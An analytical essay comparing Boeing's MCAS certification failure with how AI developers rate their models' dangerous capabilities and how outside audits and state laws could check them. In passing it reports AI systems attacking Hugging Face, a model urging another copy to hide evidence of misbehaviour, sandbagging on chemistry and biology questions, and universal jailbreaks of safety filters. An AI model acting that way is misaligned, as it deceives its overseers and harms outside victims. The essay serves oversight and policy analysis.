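OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for hacking when the model took part in the July attack. Several experts thought the attack showed Critical ability, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked through a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models met the Critical threshold, but promised a technical report.

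One of the two ways a model can qualify for a Critical rating under OpenAI's definition is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston acknowledged that this wording is open to dispute, since the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI's later evidence on Astra included a full takeover of an operating system, so the company may have been applying a strict standard consistently.

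A model can also qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The July attack fits this criterion better. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not hardened enough, or that the unreleased model did the difficult parts. On 1 September it said that Astra, which was not involved in the attack, was the first model it had designated as Critical, which left GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model used with it below the threshold.

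The attack casts more doubt on a developer's rating than any other outside evidence. But it was not a controlled test, and the experts were judging from public accounts. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asked OpenAI to explain how the threshold works if this attack did not cross it, which was a fair request regardless of who was right.

Formal outside tests have not shown such a clear conflict. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model completed none of them. If anything, this suggests that OpenAI's High rating was too severe.

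### Were the tests too easy or out of date?

Boeing's simulator tests were easier than real flight, which made MCAS look safer, whereas an easy hacking test makes a model look more dangerous. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated networks that had no defenders to interrupt an attack and fewer distractions than a real network. It also gave the model 16 attempts at each network and counted a single success as a pass, which allowed for attackers who try more than once.

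The Boeing pattern appears more clearly in the tests of safeguards. OpenAI paid specialists to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass a model's protections on many different requests. They found six complete ones in 1,375 hours. The company took the results as a sign that its main filter required great effort to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute then developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

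The institute's method was less reliable than this comparison suggests, because it succeeded on 78 per cent of the test requests only when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. But software can make 200 attempts without much trouble, and OpenAI had noticed that the more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster. An average over all the testers is a poor estimate of what the best attacker needs, just as the performance of Boeing's test pilots was a poor estimate of how an ordinary crew would perform.

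OpenAI's specialists had also run these safeguard tests with earlier models and under earlier rules about what the filter should block. The company thought that newer models might change some results, "but likely not significantly". Boeing used a similar argument in 2016, when it decided that its 2012 tests still covered the extended MCAS. OpenAI's argument was stronger because it was still using the filter it had tested, though it had changed the filter's configuration a few times.

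When measuring ability, Anthropic avoided Boeing's mistake of relying on an assessment of an earlier version. It tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safety training, as well as the final one. It used the highest score any version achieved.

METR, an outside evaluator, sent Anthropic its review of the Opus 4.6 finding in late April, more than two months after the model's release. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

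### Did the developers pass on bad results?

Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test and did not tell the FAA. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have published many results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes the British jailbreak and a finding by Apollo Research, an outside tester, that the model sometimes did badly on purpose when asked about biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August, the day after it formed them.

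The developers also gave METR material it could use against them. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic shared its survey questions and let METR publish an unredacted review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Both companies could have stopped publication. Anthropic had a general right to veto the review. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

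A company's power to block a review can affect what outsiders know even if the company never uses it, because they would not hear about a blocked review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. The published bad results therefore show that some adverse findings are released, but not how many are withheld.

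Anthropic's survey is the clearest known case of a developer misreporting an adverse result. The error was small, affecting one employee out of 16, and METR expected the company to correct it. But it favoured the company, and readers of the system card had no way to notice it.

### Is there evidence of deliberate understatement?

One way to look for bias is to see how a developer decides when its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI faced two such decisions with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could not tell whether the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it.

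OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards for High hacking ability, so it could accept that rating and release the model anyway. It was not ready for a finding of autonomy. It checked the behaviour of models used inside the company only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate if the stricter safeguards applied. Conceding autonomy might therefore have delayed the model.

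This could reflect motivated judgment, but it also has an innocent explanation. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed every test OpenAI used as a warning sign of High hacking ability, so the company had positive evidence of danger. It had no agreed warning sign for autonomy, and a company cannot assume that a model has every ability the company can't measure. Nobody has published an internal message showing that OpenAI chose its reading to protect the release date.

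*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies could drift into danger without anyone acting in bad faith. It draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers sincerely believed the launch was safe because earlier flights had survived the same fault. Under commercial pressure, the paper argues, each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve, and people who urge caution have to prove that something is wrong. The paper also uses the 737 MAX as an example, but its claim that Boeing's engineers knew the risks goes beyond the public evidence.

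Their explanation fits the Anthropic survey well. Whoever wrote the survey did not need to want a particular answer, only to expect one and query the replies that looked surprising. Deliberate bias could have produced the same questions and follow-up messages, and the published results would look the same.

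## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI models fail?

The MCAS case cannot show how often AI developers misjudge their models. It also may not show whether they tend to overstate or understate their models' capabilities, because a developer can profit from calling its product powerful, whereas Boeing had nothing to gain from calling MCAS dangerous. Most of the other differences between aircraft and AI models make a developer's self-assessment less reliable than Boeing's was.

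### What writers infer from the case

Popular writers draw a simple lesson from the MAX. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* cites it to show what happens when manufacturers in effect certify their own products. Researchers draw more specific lessons, and the evidence on MCAS supports some better than others.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, treat the crashes as a failure of self-regulation. They conclude that governments face intense pressure to hand regulatory work to companies, even where lives depend on it, and that any such arrangement needs well-funded public oversight. They propose making companies buy regulation from independent firms that the government supervises. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer spins off a safety firm, and the FAA requires that firm to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that typical pilots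 can learn to fly them within a day. Such a firm would have had good reason to test both MCAS and the pilots.

Reviewers at a separate firm would not have answered to Boeing's managers, but they might not have corrected the hazard rating. They could have used the same FAA guidance on pilot reactions and made the same mistake in good faith. Clark and Hadfield also describe the failure of private oversight by credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. After errors damaged S&P's reputation, the agency recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

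Brundage and colleagues, who want independent auditors for AI companies, infer that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest and that overseers cannot supervise what they do not understand. The second inference has better support. FAA engineers did not understand MCAS until after the first crash, but no public evidence shows that a conflict of interest produced the hazard rating. Brundage and colleagues also repeat the claim that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the MAX itself, which the inspector general's counts do not support.

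*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the crashes to argue for audits of whole systems. The argument fits MCAS closely, since Boeing tested the stabilizer movement apart from the sensor fault and the alerts. The paper cites research finding that 57 per cent of the measures used in responsible AI examine only the model, and 3 per cent examine the full system. A developer could repeat Boeing's omission by rating a model without the tools users will connect to it.

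Barkett and colleagues use the MAX as one of three examples of gradual drift into unsafe practice, but they acknowledge that the comparison with AI has limits. Drift becomes visible only after a disaster, so the current evidence from AI companies is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could measure the damage to a space shuttle's seals, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more openly than Boeing or NASA did at a comparable stage.

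The paper proposes to tell learning from drift by checking whether companies change their safety rules after new safety information or after competitive events. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which looks like learning. In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitments to delay depend on what its competitors have, which looks more like drift.

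The MAX is an imperfect example of drift. NASA had been reassured by earlier shuttle flights that returned safely despite damaged seals. Boeing had no similar record, because MCAS does not seem to have activated falsely on any passenger flight before it did so on the Lion Air aircraft. Drift better describes the period after the Lion Air crash, when the MAX kept flying although Boeing and the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could trigger MCAS.

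### Who sets the standard

Boeing had to meet a legal standard, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not be the only body deciding whether the plane was ready. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and decide whether their models meet them. With MCAS, however, the FAA's power to refuse certification was of little use because the agency did not know it had a reason to refuse.

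In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating AI through an agency like the FAA, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Aviation's safety record supports using it as a model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) reports one commercial airline accident for every two million flights worldwide. But the FAA enforces standards that engineers developed over decades, and AI has few comparable standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, finds that measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments are still largely missing.

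Khan notes in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI developers, and California can penalise a large developer that ignores its published safety framework. But liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and the California law holds a company to thresholds the company wrote.

The lesson of the MCAS case applies more strongly to AI, because Boeing's error got past a legal standard and an outside regulator, and a similar error by an AI developer would meet fewer obstacles. A partial exception is that detailed rules can also make people complacent. Boeing's authorized representatives tended to drop a concern once they found no broken requirement. A developer with no detailed rules to satisfy has less excuse for treating compliance as proof of safety.

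Because a developer can also change its thresholds, outsiders who check only the ratings could miss the more important decision.

### Accidents and attackers

Engineers can use a sensor's hours in service to estimate how often it fails. If the rate is a constant one failure in 100,000 hours, a failure today does not make another more likely tomorrow. By contrast, someone trying to misuse an AI model searches for a weakness and, after finding one, uses it repeatedly.

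Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all but one of every million possible wordings. A user who picks a wording at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting an answer. An attacker whose software tries a million random wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse and share it. The original failure rate is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger. Penetration testing, which Brundage and colleagues also discuss, is a better precedent for this kind of testing. Companies hire experts to attack their systems, and the experts combine small weaknesses as a real intruder would.

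The lack of a stable failure rate only partly weakens the comparison, because Boeing's main error was underestimating the severity of the failure by expecting too much of the crew. AI developers also have to predict what people will do. Their task is harder because, unlike trained pilots trying to save an aircraft, attackers have unknown skill and want the safeguards to fail. Attackers therefore make it more important to test assumptions about human behavior, even though they also make aviation's numerical limits a poor model for misuse.

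Some AI dangers involve no attacker, such as a model breaking out of a test environment by itself, and these are closer to aircraft accidents. Unlike MCAS, though, such a model may recognise that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this problem is growing (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### Failure data and repeat testing

Barkett and colleagues contrast Boeing's five decades of experience with the 737 with AI companies that are at most a little over ten years old. The lesson of the 737 MAX is stronger for AI developers because, with so little history, they should have less confidence in their predictions than Boeing had. But Boeing's experience also misled it, because its long record of harmless false sensor readings came from aircraft without MCAS.

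AI companies may also learn from failures more slowly than aviation does. An airline crash is public, and official investigators usually recover the flight recorders. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compromised other organisations' systems in 2026, people outside those companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. This claim may be too strong for the victims, who could notice a break-in on their own systems. But they could not see what the developer had predicted from its tests, so they could not tell which of its assumptions was wrong.

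AI developers can run the actual model thousands of times, while Boeing had to rely heavily on a simulator and could not safely let test crews fail in flight. This weakens the comparison, because developers can often measure what they would otherwise have to assume, and so have less excuse for relying on untested assumptions.

Tests of AI models need to be repeated, which is easy to do. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's software rules assume the same input always produces the same output. AI models often produce different outputs from the same input, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be safe.

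Zietsman also describes an aviation rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. A tool's approval lapses if its working environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must have the affected parts approved again. If a similar rule had covered hazard ratings, the 2012 rating would have lapsed when Boeing extended MCAS in 2016, and Boeing would have had to justify any part of the rating it wanted to keep. The rule would also suit AI developers, who change their models and the surrounding software far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

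### Grounding a fleet and withdrawing a model

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Nobody can do the same to an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have copied them. The MCAS lesson applies more strongly to these models because the developer's assessment before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

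A model that runs only on servers under the developer's control is easier to withdraw than an aircraft. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. The order came about 72 hours after Fable 5's release, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

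A quick withdrawal helps only if somebody recognises the danger in time. The FAA could have grounded the MAX on any of the 132 days between the two crashes. Software can also do its damage before anyone acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the MAX alongside Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because one of its eight servers was running old code. The lesson of the MAX therefore still applies to hosted models, because the ability to withdraw a product limits the damage from a wrong rating but does not make the rating more accurate.

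### Which way would the bias run?

If Boeing had called MCAS dangerous, it would have faced a redesign and gained no customers. An AI developer may benefit from a similar admission, because investors and customers want capable models, and officials pay attention to a company that claims to have built something dangerous. Barkett and colleagues observe that commentary on safety is part of some AI companies' commercial identity.

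Critics think these companies also use such warnings to gain political influence. Khan complains that Anthropic's chief executive has "transfixed Washington with apocalyptic warnings" while proposing that AI companies police themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. If these critics are right, a developer may have reason to rate its models too high.

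The warnings could still be sincere. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that biological and autonomy risks might soon follow, and that he also asked for binding rules that would let the government stop releases. Such rules could stop Anthropic's own products, so the request would be unusual if the warnings were only advertising, although a large company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor.

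The benefit of seeming dangerous may end at a threshold that carries costly duties. Suppose a high rating brings a developer publicity worth $20 million and requires filters that cost $5 million. The developer gains $15 million by accepting the rating. If the rating also delays the release by a month, at a cost of $100 million in lost sales, the developer loses $85 million and has a motive to find that the same model, with the same test results, falls short.

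OpenAI accepted the hacking rating it had prepared for on GPT-5.3-Codex but not a finding of autonomy, which fits this pattern, though one model is weak evidence. The suspension of Fable 5 is clearer evidence that a model's reputation for power can harm its developer, since Anthropic lost the use of a new product for nearly three weeks under an order meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners.

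The difference in incentives therefore makes the MCAS case a weaker guide to how AI companies describe their products in general, but it is still a warning about thresholds that would delay or restrict a release. Outsiders could look for conflicting claims by comparing a company's advertising with its safety documents. A company that tells customers its model can work alone for days should have difficulty arguing in those documents that the model lacks autonomy.

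Bias towards high ratings also does harm. If a developer calls every new model dangerous, the public cannot tell which warnings to take seriously. A high rating also does not prove that the developer tests well.

The people at risk also differ. Airlines and manufacturers need passengers to trust them, and Brundage and colleagues attribute part of aviation's exceptional safety record to this shared interest. A hospital that suffers an attack planned with an AI model may never have been the developer's customer, in which case it cannot protect itself by switching to another developer. AI developers therefore face weaker market pressure to rate dangers accurately, so the lesson of the MCAS case applies more strongly to them.

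### How much can one disaster prove?

The MCAS case alone is enough to show that qualified engineers can follow an accepted method, satisfy a regulator and still reach a badly wrong hazard rating. Anyone who defends an AI developer's finding only by citing its staff's skill and sincerity has to explain why those qualities did not prevent Boeing's error.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Davis and colleagues describe such accidents as rare in highly regulated industries. Authorized representatives have approved many designs and parts, and most of those approvals did not lead to a crash.

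Counting crashes understates wrong approvals, because a wrongly approved system may never encounter the conditions that would expose its flaws. Clark and Hadfield cite an analysis of the FAA's audits from 2005 to 2008 that found 45 cases in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one, there was no evidence that anyone had carried out critical tests on a new engine component. Without the total number of certifications, these cases cannot give an error rate either, and they largely predate the current form of delegation.

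An invented example shows how far the possible measures can diverge. If manufacturers' staff make 1,000 hazard ratings, 20 are too low, and each of those 20 has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident, one accident will follow on average.

| What an observer counts | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|
| Accidents among all ratings | 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% |
| Wrong ratings among all ratings | 20 in 1,000, or 2% |
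| Wrong ratings among investigated disasters of this kind | 1 in 1, or 100% |

Judging self-assessment requires the figure in the second row, which nobody has published for aircraft or AI. It also requires the same figure for outside assessors, because they make mistakes too. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* defends delegation on the ground that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, who know the aircraft better. If the company's staff underrated 2 per cent of hazards and government staff underrated 4 per cent, self-assessment would be safer despite the conflict of interest, and the MCAS case cannot rule that out.

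A short run of successes is also weak evidence of safety. In August 2023, according to the same blog, FAA officials tried to give Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 on the basis of three inspections. Three faultless aircraft would still have been compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with faults in up to 63 per cent of the fleet (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, 30 AI model releases without a disaster would be compatible with a disaster rate of almost 10 per cent per release. This calculation assumes that the next model resembles the last 30, but developers release new models largely because they can do more than the old ones.

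## What outside checks could catch an understated capability?

Outside checkers have the best chance of catching an understated capability if they can test the whole product under realistic conditions, repeat the tests when it changes, and hear from the company's staff directly. The company should also have no say in who checks it. As of December 2026, none of the American laws, bills and voluntary pledges clearly met all of these conditions. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its own rules, and a developer can follow its rules and still rate a model wrongly.

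### Five requirements

Five weaknesses allowed the MCAS error to survive, and each suggests a requirement for checking AI models:

- The checker sees the whole system. Boeing tested the stabilizer movement apart from the sensor fault, and nobody at the FAA combined what its separate offices knew.
- The tests reproduce real conditions. Boeing's test pilots never faced the alerts that a false sensor reading sets off.
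- Any material change reopens the rating. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speed and kept a rating based on tests of the weaker version.
- Staff can report to the authority without their employer's consent. Boeing's authorized representatives asked about repeated activations and false sensor data, but the FAA never heard their questions.
- The company neither chooses the checker nor can dismiss it. Boeing appointed and supervised its representatives.

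Realistic tests would probably have done the most to correct the MCAS rating. The evidence for using independently selected checkers is weaker, since an outsider might have agreed with the rating. But a checker the company can't dismiss is freer to ask for an awkward test.

With AI, the whole system includes the tools and filters around a model, and versions that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. A developer might have its public chatbot audited while its engineers use a version with far wider permissions. Or, after an auditor approves a model, the developer might connect it to a new tool or relax a filter.

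### How deep an audit has to go

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word, and at the highest they allow that it may be lying. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
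| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages; any decision they want to examine | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring |
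| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, its writers considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year with some investment. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027, but were unsure.

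A level 1 audit would probably miss an error like Boeing's. The paper's example of a level 1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion could be true even if the model had the ability and the auditors failed to draw it out.

At level 2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests. This would expose a company that had invented or cherry-picked its results, but an auditor who reran Boeing's simulator tests would have got the same answer as Boeing. Level 2 auditors are also supposed to attack the model in ways the company did not try and look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Unlike reruns, these extra tests could correct an honest mistake, so auditors need the freedom to design them. The paper recommends giving auditors this freedom and letting them widen an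 audit when they find something unexpected.

Audit levels 3 and 4 mainly add protection against concealment. That would matter if a developer were hiding a dangerous model, but the engineers who first rated MCAS probably believed their rating. A level 2 audit with well-designed tests may be more useful for catching a sincere error than a level 3 audit that relies on the developer's tests.

Auditors also need a version of the model without its safety guardrails to estimate the most it could do. They may need to train the model further themselves, and they need enough computing power to repeat their tests. The company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train later models on the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

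If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, the company could keep a low rating by withholding the evidence against it.

### When a change should reopen a rating

In the paper's scheme, each audit conclusion applies to a named model version, its safety settings and the way users access it, and lapses when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, look again after each release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily.

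Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Boeing made that judgment for MCAS, and the paper acknowledges that the AI field has no agreed standard. One solution would be to set a numerical trigger in advance. Suppose an audited model succeeds in 12 per cent of simulated break-ins. After each update, the auditor runs 20 fresh tasks of the same kind and reopens the rating if the model solves six or more. If the model's ability has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent.

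Such a test takes few resources but is not very sensitive. If the update had raised the model's true success rate to 30 per cent, a 20-task test would miss the rise about two times in five. A developer that updates its models often would need either larger samples or a full reassessment at fixed intervals in addition to the test.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois has the first American law to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires such an audit.

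From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public disclosure, and assesses its internal controls.

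The developer writes the framework, which must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. If the framework specifies one attempt at each test, a model that would cross a threshold with five attempts still counts as below it, and the auditor could confirm that the developer had followed the framework. Similarly, Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process for the MAX.

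An Illinois auditor might still be able to question the rating, because the framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If those standards came to require repeated attempts, the auditor could ask why the developer had made only one.

The Act is stronger on access to documents. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, which protects trade secrets but makes a long technical argument harder to check.

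Developers must publish a new summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a substantially modified model, but they describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. A model released just after an audit could also be on sale for almost a year before the next one.

The Illinois Act gives employees whistleblower protection and confidential channels for raising safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a dangerous ability might not qualify. A separate amendment bans retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). That may not help someone in the position of Boeing's representatives, who had worrying results but no violation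 to report.

Illinois also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Punishing an honest and reasonable mistake would be harsh, but the exemption means that the ban cannot replace a second test.

### Did California's SB 813 become law?

California's SB 813 became law as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also announced that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states that the bill failed.

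The institute describes a bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but the version that reached an Assembly committee in July 2026 lists no such protection among its provisions (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). It would have a state commission write two kinds of standard for auditing AI. A minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, and an advanced standard would cover how safe a system is in operation, how people might misuse it, and whether it needs periodic reassessment.

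The advanced standard comes closer than the Illinois audit to being a check on whether a developer's rating is right. Much depends on how the commission writes the standard, and the bill did not require any developer to seek an assessment.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers, and the public can report misconduct by them (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Auditors may not take a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law no longer mentions this. If that restriction is gone, an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has some reason to be lenient.

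### Pilots, bills and pledges

Several other schemes rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI systems or companies. Connecticut's pilot, enacted in spring 2026, allows up to five of them. The Institute for Law & AI says their certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't make it immune. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit how they manage risk. The auditors would report to federal overseers, so unfavourable findings could reach people outside the company.

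Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, which President Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an internal team check that products work as intended, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee oversee AI development. The accord does not mention government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times.

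Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could see internal versions of a model and notice changes as they happen, and worried employees could easily find them. But the company invites them, and because the pledge is voluntary, it can presumably ask them to leave.

Federal testing is voluntary too. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with five developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

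Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to request access to the model. The developer therefore does not choose who evaluates its model. However, the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so it needs a reason to pick one. The FAA did not know in 2016 that it had a reason to look at MCAS.

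The table compares the American schemes with the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Scheme | Sees the whole system | Tests under real conditions | Changes reopen the rating | Staff can report directly | Company cannot choose the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Partly, through documents | Not required | Partly | Yes, with limits | No |
| California standards and register | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Protects auditors' staff | No |
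| Connecticut pilot, FRONTIER Act bill, White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Level 2 audit | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly, in interviews | Not guaranteed |
| Level 3 audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, in interviews | Company does not pay |

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

People who all want outside checks disagree about the last column. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a verifier whose client can hire someone else next year has a financial reason to be lenient. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment.

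An insurer may have more reason than an auditor paid by the developer to expose an understated capability. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract after a harsh report. Such a report would cost the auditor $2.5 million over five years. Now suppose an insurer has sold the same developer $500 million of cover. If it puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 per cent when the true figure is 3 per cent, it undercharges by about $10 million a year, so it has good reason to check the risk carefully.

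But the insurer's loss is capped at $500 million. If a disaster did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for 1 per cent of it and have little reason to worry about the rest. Insurers also price risks from past claims, and there have been few AI disasters to learn from. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI, and less useful for the very uncertain dangers of developing the most advanced models. Capability thresholds mostly address those dangers.

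Supporters of private verifiers reply that licensing will keep the verifiers honest. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the model, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts compete to verify them. A verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients, so it should fear that more than losing a single client. California's commission, for example, would write procedures for removing auditors who misreport results or have conflicts of interest.

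This reply depends on how well the government can spot a lenient verifier. If the dangers are rare, a verifier could approve weak ratings for years before anything went wrong. Competition might then favour the most lenient verifier, as it did among credit rating agencies.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. Such a test would address the main weakness of the Illinois law, but it does not settle who should pay for it. A carmaker that could choose among crash-test laboratories would probably learn which was the most lenient.

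Brundage and colleagues accept that banning payment by results, as Illinois does, is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They point to rules in other fields that treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Those limits would be hard for an AI auditor to meet because there are few frontier developers. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within 15 per cent, and ten to stay within 10 per cent. It could take on other kinds of work, but then it might have fewer specialists in the most dangerous models.

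The paper requires someone other than the company to pay for level 3 audits. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Private experts would still do the audits, but they could no longer hope to win repeat business by pleasing the developer. The regulator would need to know which auditors are competent.

Brundage's institute, AVERI, has received money from both Fathom and an AI insurance company, according to Fortune (2026). Both also have staff among the paper's many co-authors. Each backer would gain from a different outcome in this dispute, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

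### Who decides what the public learns?

An independent auditor is of limited use to outsiders if the company can edit the report. A columnist in Financial Express accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting independent scrutiny without letting the evaluators decide what to publish. But he also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI calls for editorial independence.

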